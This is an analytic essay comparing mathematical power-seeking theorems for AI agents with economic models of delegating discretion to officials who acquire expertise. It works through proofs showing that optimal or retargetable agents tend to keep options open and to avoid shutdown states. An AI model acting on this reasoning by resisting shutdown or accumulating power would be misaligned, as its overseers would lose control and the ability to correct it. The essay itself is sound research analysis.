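# Power-seeking theorems and models of delegation to agents who acquire expertise

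## What are the two theories about?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents. They describe environments in which the best way to pursue most goals an agent might have is to keep a wide range of options open. Delegation models come from political science and economics. In these models, one party, such as a legislature, hands a decision to another, such as a government agency, and must choose how much freedom to give it. In some delegation models, becoming an expert takes effort, which agents may be willing to make because experts get more freedom. Options are valuable in both theories, but the two grew out of different problems and use different terms.

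### The instrumental convergence thesis

The power-seeking theorems began as an attempt to test an informal idea. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems, for example, would tend to model their own operation, improve themselves, and turn their goals into utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes.

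The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, achieving any of several instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the standard example. If an agent's goal lies some way in the future, and the agent could still act on it then, it has a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own survival. Other candidates are resources, information, cognitive improvement and keeping one's options open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these count as power, since each increases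 what an agent can achieve.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with most goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

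### The charge of anthropomorphism

Evolution can explain why humans often want to survive and to have influence over others, but machines have no evolutionary history. Critics including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, Steven Pinker, and Melanie Mitchell have therefore suspected that people who fear power-hungry AI are simply projecting human motives onto software.

Bostrom had tried to prevent this reading from the start. He argued that an artificial mind could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal, and need not care intrinsically about food, status or its own life. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns, which averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to fill out tax forms. Self-preservation in a machine would likewise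 come from reasoning about the means to its ends.

This is a good answer to the charge, but it leaves the thesis vague, because "a wide range" of goals and situations is too imprecise to check. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with a formal model in which one can compare goals and prove which behavior is optimal for most of them. Thorstad, less flatteringly, says that theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

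### A Markov decision process with three states

Turner and colleagues use the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each step, an agent is in one of a set of states and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there.

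Suppose a robot is in a building with three states: a desk, a corridor and a workshop. At the desk, it can stay or step into the corridor. From the corridor, it can return to the desk or enter the workshop. The workshop door locks behind it, so it stays there permanently, which makes the workshop a terminal state. No outcome depends on chance. The reward is 1/2 at the desk, 0 in the corridor and 1 in the workshop.

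A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot has two choices at the desk, two in the corridor and one in the workshop, so it has four policies. To compare them we need a discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. When γ is close to 1 the agent is patient, and when γ is close to 0 it cares about little beyond the present. The value of a policy is the sum of all the discounted rewards it brings. Starting at the desk:

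- staying there forever is worth 1/2 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + …, which equals 1/(2(1 − γ));
- walking to the workshop is worth 1/2 + 0 + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals 1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, staying at the desk is worth 5 and walking to the workshop is worth 8.6. With γ = 0.3, staying is worth about 0.71 and walking about 0.63. The two are equal at γ = 1/2. The robot could also pace between desk and corridor, but with these rewards that is always worse than sitting still. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Starting at the desk, an optimal policy takes a patient robot, with γ above 1/2, to the workshop and keeps an impatient one where it is.

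Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents". This is attractive because the calculation doesn't involve ambition or fear, so if optimal policies favour power, human psychology cannot be the reason.

But a single reward function proves very little. If we swap the rewards of the desk and the workshop, the robot should stay at the desk however patient it is. Turner and colleagues therefore ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They measure a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do starting from that state.

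Tarsney notes that theorems of this kind, though precise, assume a fairly specific picture of goals, in which an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent may rank the final outcomes in any way.

### Delegation and the ally principle

Political scientists came to study the value of options through a practical problem with delegation. Legislatures leave many decisions to agencies, mainly because agencies know things that legislators do not. But agencies have their own views and may use their authority for ends the legislature dislikes. The party that grants authority is called the principal, and the party that uses it is called the agent.

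The standard model is spatial, meaning that it places all possible outcomes on a line. Each party has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and is worse off the further the actual outcome is from that point. The agent chooses a policy, which here means a government policy and not the rule of an MDP. The outcome is y = x + ω, where x is the policy and ω is a random shock that stands for everything about the world that the policymaker does not control.

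Suppose a legislature wants to keep a fish stock at a target level, which we call 0. Fishing restrictions raise the stock by x (a negative x means looser rules), and natural conditions shift it by ω, which is equally likely to be +2 (a good year) or −2 (a bad year). The legislature cannot tell which kind of year it is. If it sets x = 0, it misses its target by 2 every time, and no other fixed policy does better on average. A fisheries agency can see ω, but it wants slightly more fish than the legislature does, so its ideal point is 1. If the legislature lets the agency choose x, the agency sets x = −1 in good years and x = 3 in bad years, and the stock is always 1. The legislature then misses its target by 1 instead of 2, so it gains by delegating. If the agency's ideal point were 3, the stock would always be 3, and the legislature would do better to keep the decision.

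This example contains the full standard argument for the ally principle, the claim that a principal does best to delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. An informed agent with full discretion cancels the shock and delivers its own ideal point every time. The principal's loss is then the distance between the two ideal points, so the nearest agent gives the smallest loss.

Principals rarely let an agent choose any policy it likes. In many models the agent must choose a policy between −D and D, and this interval is its discretion. If D = 2, the agency with an ideal point of 1 can still set −1 in good years. In bad years it wants 3 but can only set 2, which puts the stock exactly on the legislature's target. The limit reduces the average miss from 1 to 1/2. For an agency with an ideal point of 1/2, the same limit reduces the average miss to 1/4, so the closer agency is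 still the better choice.

Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, stresses that choosing an agent is separate from choosing how much discretion to give it. In a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty, where agencies are bad at carrying out policy, the legislature gives more discretion to an ideologically distant agent than to a near one, but still prefers the near one. Jo adds that the ally principle requires agents to be fully informed and to differ only in ideology. The evidence from actual legislatures is mixed. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in their 1999 book *Delegating Powers*, found that the US Congress delegated less when different parties held the presidency and Congress, which fits the principle. Craig Volden found no such link in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996. These tests are indirect because researchers have no good measure of what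 agencies want.

Another, less visible assumption is that uncertainty is fixed relative to policies. In the fishery, the same ω is added to every x, so an agent who knows ω can hit any point on the line exactly. The agent could not do this if some policies were riskier than others in ways that even an expert could not foresee. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) showed that surprisingly many results in this literature depend on this assumption. The paper also added the cost of specialising, which the basic model leaves out.

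### When the agent has to buy its expertise

In the fishery example, the agency could simply see what kind of year it was. It already had its expertise, and the legislature only had to decide whether to use it. Epstein and O'Halloran's models make the same assumption, as does an older ideal of the civil service, in which politicians need only find neutral experts, hire them and leave them alone.

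Gailmard and Patty dropped this assumption in *Slackers and Zealots*, a 2007 article on the American civil service. In their model expertise is endogenous, meaning that an agent has it only if it chooses to make the effort to acquire it. Expertise is also largely specific to the job. Someone who has mastered an agency's records system and the details of its policy area cannot sell much of that knowledge elsewhere. The effort comes early and the benefit depends on what the legislature does later, so an official may sensibly decide not to bother.

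The fishery example shows why discretion affects whether an agency acquires expertise. Suppose the agency starts out knowing no more than the legislature, and learning ω takes effort that it dislikes as much as missing its ideal point by one unit. If it can choose any x, an uninformed agency misses its ideal point of 1 by an average of at least 2, while an informed one never misses. The improvement of 2 outweighs the effort, so the agency learns ω. If D = 0, the agency must choose x = 0 whatever it knows. The stock is then 2 or −2, so the agency misses by 1 or 3, an average of 2, whether or not it knows ω. It therefore has no reason to make any effort to learn. Gailmard and Patty prove more generally that an informed agent with no discretion does no better than an uninformed one, and that an agent's expected policy payoff never falls as D grows.

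So the legislature can no longer take the supply of experts as given, because the discretion it offers helps determine whether there will be any. In Gailmard and Patty's model, discretion is a reward for acquiring expertise, but only officials who care about policy value it. The argument for the ally principle no longer holds either. An uninformed agency that shares the legislature's ideal point misses the target by 2, while the informed agency with an ideal point of 1 misses by 1.

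### The question

An agent's menu is the set of options it can choose from. The robot's menu is the set of paths open to it from where it stands, and the agency's is the interval from −D to D. In both theories, agents will give something up to get a larger menu. This similarity does not by itself make the delegation models a special case of the power-seeking theorems, with the legislature as part of the environment and expertise as one more route to power.

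The two theories may not be about the same thing. Turner and colleagues compare sets of options across many possible goals, while Gailmard and Patty's official has one ideal point, which the legislature knows. The official must also get options from a legislature that has its own interests and can refuse, whereas the robot finds its options in the layout of the building. Bostrom comes close to the official's situation when he discusses agents that alter their own goals. An agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, because partners who cannot trust it will not make deals with it. The agent would also gain options this way, but by becoming more acceptable to others.

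Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory, a related theory from economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Their survey of related work does not include the delegation models. In both the power-seeking theorems and the delegation models, agents value a larger menu. Does "a larger menu" mean the same thing in both?

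## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

In the power-seeking theorems, one menu is larger than another if it includes every option on the other menu, possibly after some states are swapped, and at least one more. Turner and colleagues prove that, for at least half the variants of any reward function, the best option on the larger menu is at least as good as the best option on the smaller one. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the work is in deciding what counts as an option.

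### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe each option by where it takes the agent. A visit distribution records how much time the agent spends in each state under a given policy, with later steps discounted in the usual way. With γ = 0.9, the robot at its desk has three:

| Policy | Desk | Corridor | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the workshop | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
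| Pace between desk and corridor | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). We find a policy's value by multiplying each entry in its row by the reward for that state and adding the results. With rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1, the three rows give values of 5, 8.6 and 2.63. The robot has four policies but only three visit distributions, because its choice in the corridor makes no difference if it never leaves the desk.

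The table depends on the layout of the building and on γ, but not on the rewards, so we can hold the menu fixed and try out different goals.

Some options can never be the single best choice. Suppose the robot could also stand still in the corridor, which would add the row (1, 9, 0). Pacing would then be a weighted average of staying at the desk (47%) and standing in the corridor (53%), so its value could never exceed both of theirs. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and ignore them. In the original building, where the robot cannot stop in the corridor, pacing is non-dominated because it is the best option if only the corridor carries a reward.

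### The POWER of a state

The measure of power, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward at s itself, and E means the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward for starting in s, whatever it does next. The factor in front divides by the total discounted visits after the first step, γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This division makes POWER an average reward per step, which we can compare across discount rates.

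In a terminal state the agent has no choices left, so the formula reduces to the expected reward there. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, that expected reward is 1/2. If the agent can instead reach any of k states in one step and stay in whichever it picks, its POWER is the expected value of the highest of k draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). One option gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and nine give 9/10. Each extra option adds less than the one before, from 1/6 for the second to less than 1/100 for the tenth.

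These figures apply only when the agent can stay in each state it chooses. If we lock the workshop, the robot can still reach the desk and the corridor, but it can stay only at the desk. The POWER of the desk is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9. This is less than 2/3 because the robot can collect the corridor's reward at most every other step.

An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. For a patient agent, most of the large differences in POWER come from moves it cannot quickly undo. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

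POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. A general claim about power therefore has to cover many distributions.

### Copies, swaps and votes

Suppose the robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a landing with one room beyond it, and the right door to a landing with two. Every door locks behind the robot. The right-hand menu has more rooms, but it doesn't include the left-hand menu, since the rooms are different.

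The trips to the right rooms include a copy of the trip to the left room. If we swap the labels of the two landings, and swap the left room's label with that of one of the right rooms, the trip to the left room becomes a trip to that right room. In general, menu B contains a copy of menu A if some swap of this kind turns every option in A into an option in B. The swap must exchange states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged, so that doing it twice restores the original.

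We can relabel rewards in the same way. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we get by reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the three rooms have rewards of 10, 5 and 0. Reassigning these among the rooms gives six reward functions, and in four of them the best room is on the right. (The full orbit also moves rewards to and from the hall and the landings.) Turner and colleagues say that one menu "tends to" be better than another if, in every orbit, it has the more valuable best option under at least as many reward functions as the other does.

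The central step of the proof shows that a menu containing a copy of another cannot lose this vote. Write best(M, r) for the value of the best option in menu M under reward function r. Let φ be the swap that copies A into B, so that φA is the copy and φr is r with its rewards swapped. If we swap the states in an option and also swap the rewards, the option's value stays the same. Now suppose that r favours the smaller menu, so that best(A, r) > best(B, r). Then:

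- best(B, φr) ≥ best(φA, φr) = best(A, r), because B includes φA;
- best(A, r) > best(B, r), by assumption;
- best(B, r) ≥ best(φA, r) = best(A, φr), because B includes φA and φ undoes itself.

Together these give best(B, φr) > best(A, φr). Every reward function that favours A therefore has a partner that favours B. No two of these reward functions share a partner, because swapping back recovers the original. So at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

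The argument doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the left room is worth 0 and the right rooms are worth 5 and 10. Swapping the values of the left room and the room worth 5 still leaves the best room on the right, so the swap doesn't turn this case, which favors going right, into one that favors going left.

The argument still holds if only A's non-dominated options are copied, because the dominated ones never raise the maximum. The same chain of inequalities also holds for the expected value of the best option under a distribution of reward functions, as a claim about POWER requires.

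### The theorems and their conditions

By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s include a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s tends to have at least as much POWER as s′ at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then s′ does not tend to have at least as much POWER as s for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Then, again at every discount rate:

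- a tends to seek at least as much POWER as a′, provided that the agent cannot return to its current state after taking a′;
- a tends to be optimal at least as often as a′, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now.

The proviso about optimality is needed because swapping the rewards can also change the value of other actions. If a third door in the hall led to the same rooms, for example, the swap might make that door the best choice.

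In the hall, both provisos hold, so the right door tends to be optimal. But Proposition 6.9 requires the trips to match exactly. If the left room opened directly off the hall, the robot would reach it one step sooner than any room on the right. No swap would then make the trips identical, and the proposition would not apply. Turner and colleagues concede that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

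Their main result, Theorem 6.13, avoids the difficulty by setting γ = 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over the long run, so the steps it takes on the way don't matter. Its options are recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time it eventually spends in each state. The robot at its desk has three: all its time at the desk, all in the workshop, or half at the desk and half in the corridor.

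Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run options. The theorem requires that D contain a copy of D′ and that no option in D or D′ share a state with any remaining non-dominated option. Under those conditions, policies that maximise average reward tend to end up in D at least as often as in D′. Turner and colleagues add that the reverse tendency fails if D has a non-dominated option outside the copy.

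Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. Suppose an agent could stay forever in state x or in some other state. Then policies that maximise average reward tend to end up somewhere other than x. If the agent could also stay forever in a third state, the reverse tendency does not hold.

The result about shutdown follows almost immediately. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. An agent that is going to end up somewhere else must therefore never enter it, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. This last step works only for terminal states. The corollary also implies that a robot that could stay forever in the middle of a room will tend not to settle there, but the robot may still pass through because it can leave.

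Suppose the robot could stay permanently in any of nine states or shut down, and that the ten rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Each of the ten options is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 9/10. The POWER of having the nine options is the average of their highest reward. This is also 9/10, because for any given value of that highest reward, the probability that shutdown's reward is lower equals that value. The two quantities are still different, since halving all the rewards reduces POWER to 9/20 without changing the probability.

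A probability of this kind describes goals picked at random, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes that it supports serious worries about catastrophe. The mathematics also has a gap. The corollary is about agents that do not discount at all, and Turner and colleagues leave its connection to what is optimal when γ is close to 1 for future work. Proposition 6.9 covers some of these cases. For example, if the robot must either shut down or step into a room where it can wait indefinitely, waiting is an exact copy of being shut down, and entering the room tends to be optimal at any discount rate.

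### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix, with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action, which seeks more POWER, is optimal with probability only 1/3.

A simple building produces the same numbers. From the entrance, the robot can go to a lounge or to a passage. It can stay in the lounge as long as it likes or move on to the passage, where it must enter one of two rooms that lock behind it. The robot can end up in three places from the lounge but only two from the passage, which gives 3/4 and 2/3. But two times in three, the best of the three places is one of the locked rooms, and then a very patient robot should go straight to the passage, because stopping in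 the lounge would only give it one step less in the best room.

The two measures can disagree because POWER is a mean, which depends on how much an extra option is worth, while the vote depends only on how often that option is best. They agree at a fork where the actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

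### Agents that are not optimal

The definition of POWER assumes that an agent always finds the best policy. This implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice of numbers wins. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five terminal states, but two of them can be reached only by two particular actions out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent acting at random has POWER 1/2. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states it has 3/4, and once it knows how to reach all five it has 5/6.

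So an agent can gain POWER by learning, without any change in its surroundings. What it knows also affects where it has more POWER. One branch of the environment holds two of the easy states, and the other holds the remaining easy state and both hidden ones. An agent that knows everything has more POWER on the branch with three states, but an agent that has not found the hidden states has more on the branch with two. This is the closest the power-seeking theorems come to addressing expertise.

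*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a probability of choosing each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The swap in the earlier proof had this property, and the same pairing argument shows that at least as many parameters in each orbit make B more likely as make A more likely.

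If n different permutations do this, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many members of each orbit lead to B. In the shutdown example, we can swap shutdown with each of the nine lasting states, so n = 9. Any ten distinct rewards can be assigned to the ten states in 10! ways, and 9! of these, exactly one in ten, give shutdown the highest reward. We no longer need to assume that rewards are uniform or independent.

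Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified version of Pac-Man to illustrate how little rationality the result requires. The game has only three outcomes: the player eats an apple, eats a cherry, or dies at once to a ghost. Their utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of survival for an agent that picks the best outcome, one that picks the worst, one that favours better outcomes without always choosing the best (a Boltzmann-rational agent), and one that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 (a satisficer).

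| Utility of apple, cherry, death | Best | Worst | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 1/2 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 1/2 |

The first three agents are more likely to survive than to die in four cases out of six. The satisficer is more likely to survive in two cases and equally likely to survive or die in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as B contains several copies of A.

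Oddly, an agent trying to do as badly as possible stays alive as often as one trying to do well. This is because the result depends on the number of outcomes of each kind, and the model has two ways to survive and one way to die. An agent that chose an outcome at random would survive two times in three for the same reason. The result is therefore very general, but it depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the model had two kinds of death, the agent would be as likely to die as to survive.

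What the parameter controls also matters. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If an agent chooses its first action to maximize immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions make it avoid the ladder as make it climb down. But if every other action led to death, an agent that chose among final outcomes would tend to take the ladder. Retargetability over actions and retargetability over outcomes can thus produce opposite tendencies, and Turner and Tadepalli regard only the outcome kind as much of a concern.

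An agent also has to be competent before anyone can retarget it. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards outside that room will make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that different rewards can lead it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train agents for many different tasks. They don't prove this, but it is a plausible reason to expect the condition to hold more often as AI improves.

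### Power as a set of lotteries

In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent passes through choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes, with no rewards along the way. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent's menu is the set of lotteries it can bring about. The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

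Tarsney uses a random agent instead of an orbit. The agent's utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, so permuting a function's utilities among the outcomes doesn't change its probability. It is also regular, so it rules out no region of possible utilities, and it gives probability zero to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The random agent breaks ties by chance.

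A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent facing two positions is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Whether power is convergent depends on how we define power, and Tarsney compares several definitions.

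The simplest notion of power is inclusion: one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one extra. Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The larger menu can never be worse, because the agent can still choose anything on the smaller one. And for any extra lottery, a standard theorem about separating a point from a convex set implies that some utility function ranks it above everything on the smaller menu. Slightly different utility functions rank it the same way, so by regularity a random agent has a positive chance of strictly preferring the larger menu. The agent might also be indifferent, so the convergence is not absolute. For example, suppose one position guarantees outcome 1 and the other offers a choice between outcomes 1 and 2. If no two outcomes have the same utility, the agent prefers the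 choice half the time and is otherwise indifferent. If it picks at random when indifferent, it takes the larger menu with probability 3/4.

Interiority is a more demanding relation, which requires every lottery on the smaller menu to lie strictly inside the larger one, so that the agent could shift a little probability in any direction from any of them. Suppose one position gives three outcomes equal chances, and another lets the agent raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The second position raises an agent's chance of getting the only outcome it values from 1/3 to 1/2, or its chance of avoiding the only outcome it dislikes from 2/3 to 3/4. Proposition 2 is that power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Whatever the agent's favourite lottery on the smaller menu, the larger menu has one that moves some probability from a worse outcome to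 a better one. The agent would also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger menu.

But most real actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also considers permuted inclusion, in which the larger menu need only include the smaller one after some permutation of the outcomes. This is close to the idea of containing a copy. Proposition 3 shows that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. Given a menu and its permuted version, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either one, by symmetry, and adding lotteries to the permuted version cannot make it worse. However, a random agent is not necessarily strictly more likely to choose the option with strictly more power in this sense.

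Tarsney shows this with a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. Yet an agent should go down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which happens half the time. The second lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway. With independent uniform utilities, the average value is 19/36 for going down and 1/2 for going up, so going down is better on average even though agents are no more likely to choose it.

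The same example conflicts with one part of Theorem 6.13. If we treat the three outcomes as terminal states, the lower menu contains a copy of the upper one and has a non-dominated option left over, so the theorem implies that the reverse tendency fails. But swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns every reward function that favors one branch into one that favors the other, so every orbit is tied and the tendency holds in both directions. This doesn't affect the main part of the theorem, that at least as many reward functions in each orbit favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Nor does it affect the corollary about shutdown, where the extra option is a separate state that can have the highest reward when all the others are low.

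Tarsney combines the ideas to recover a strict result. If the larger menu strictly contains a permuted copy of the smaller one, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger menu. Proposition 5 shows that the definition cannot be loosened far enough to rank every pair of positions.

Suppose there are n outcomes. In one position the agent can eliminate any single outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the others. In the other position it can boost any single outcome to a probability of 3/(n + 2), leaving 1/(n + 2) for each of the rest. Now compare two types of agent:

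- An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome utility 0 and all the others utility 1. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it 1, and boosting a good one gives it (n + 1)/(n + 2).
- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome utility 1 and all the others utility 0. Eliminating a bad outcome gives it 1/(n − 1), and boosting the good one gives it 3/(n + 2), which is always more.

With ten outcomes, the easily pleased agent compares 1 with 0.92 and eliminates, while its opposite compares 0.11 with 0.25 and boosts. Relabelling the outcomes changes neither choice. Every member of one orbit therefore eliminates and every member of another boosts, so neither position can have a majority in every orbit. Neither type of agent is regular, but regular distributions can approximate both as closely as we like. Any ranking that covers every pair of positions will therefore sometimes fail to predict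 which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. POWER gives every state a number only after we have picked a distribution of reward functions, and a different distribution can reverse the order.

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than this, whatever its goals, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theorems are therefore most informative about an agent with a realistic chance of nearly complete control. They are much less informative about an agent surrounded by others of similar strength, for whom seeking power is risky and may mean giving up something else it wants, such as a quiet life.

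## Why would an agent pay to become an expert in return for discretion?

Government officials get their discretion over policy from a legislature that can refuse it, and they may have to give something up in return. In Gailmard and Patty's model, some officials work to become experts, and later turn down better-paid jobs, because the legislature gives experts more discretion. Whether this happens depends on how much the official values discretion and how much the legislature loses by granting it.

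### A game in two periods

The players are a legislature and its agent, an official. As in the fishery example, the official chooses a policy x each period, the outcome is y = x + ω, and the legislature's loss is the distance between the outcome and its target of 0. The shock ω is new each period and has a mean and median of zero.

Officials come in two types. A zealot has an ideal point b, which is above 0, and loses one unit for every unit of distance between b and the outcome. A slacker cares only about pay and effort. Everyone knows b and the share of zealots among recruits, z, but only the officials themselves know which type they are. The game then runs as follows:

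1. The legislature sets D₁, the discretion of a new recruit, who may choose any x from −D₁ to D₁.
2. The recruit decides whether to pay a cost c to become an expert.
3. The shock occurs. An expert sees it before choosing x, and a non-expert does not.
4. The official decides whether to try to stay for the second period. Those who try keep the job with probability ρ, which measures job security.
5. If the official stays, the legislature sets their discretion again, now knowing whether they are an expert. If not, a new recruit takes the job and starts from step 1.

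In the second period, the government pays r and outside employers pay a higher wage, w. Zealots who leave still care about policy, so they care who replaces them. The legislature cannot pay a bonus for expertise, or reward or punish officials for how their policies turn out, so discretion is the only reward it can adjust.

### What discretion is worth to each side

Lemma 1 covers officials who cannot see the shock. An uninformed zealot sets x = b if that is within the limit, and otherwise sets x = D, the limit. Slackers don't mind which policy they choose, so Gailmard and Patty assume that an uninformed slacker does the same. By Lemma 2, an expert zealot sets x = b − ω, which makes the outcome b. If the limit rules that out, the zealot chooses the nearest policy allowed.

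Lemma 3 confirms that, as in the fishery, expertise is useless when D = 0 and more discretion never hurts a zealot. It also shows that expertise never makes the choice of policy worse, because an expert can always ignore the shock, and that an uninformed official gains nothing from discretion beyond b, because they would never set x above b.

A small example puts numbers on this. Suppose that ω is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that b = 1/2. With D = 1, an expert zealot sets x = −1/2 when the shock is 1 and x = 1/2 when it is 0, and hits their ideal point both times. When the shock is −1 they want x = 3/2 but can only set x = 1, so the outcome is 0 and they miss by 1/2. Their average loss is therefore 1/6. The same calculation for four levels of discretion gives these expected losses:

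| D | Zealot, informed | Zealot, uninformed | Value of learning | Legislature, informed official | Legislature, uninformed official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 3/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The value of learning rises with discretion, from 0 to 2/3. Up to D = 1, the legislature also gains from giving an expert more discretion, because the expert uses it to cancel shocks. Beyond D = 1, the legislature loses, because the expert uses the extra discretion only when the shock is −1, to move the outcome away from 0 and towards 1/2. The legislature therefore chooses D = 1, while the zealot would prefer 3/2.

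An uninformed official given discretion cannot cancel anything and only adds 1/2 to every outcome, which raises the legislature's average loss from 2/3 to 5/6. The legislature therefore wants to give discretion to experts and withhold it from everyone else, which is why discretion can act as a reward.

Lemma 3 also states that learning is worth something whenever D is above zero, which is not quite right. Suppose b = 3/2 and D = 1/2. The official then wants x to be at least 1/2 whatever the shock, so they always choose 1/2 and expertise changes nothing. Gailmard and Patty excluded such cases with an explicit assumption in their 2004 draft.

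### When officials stay and when they learn

Slackers leave after the first period because outside jobs pay more. They never become experts, since expertise would cost them c without changing what the government or anyone else pays them. Both results hold in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of plans in which nobody would gain by changing only their own (Lemma 5).

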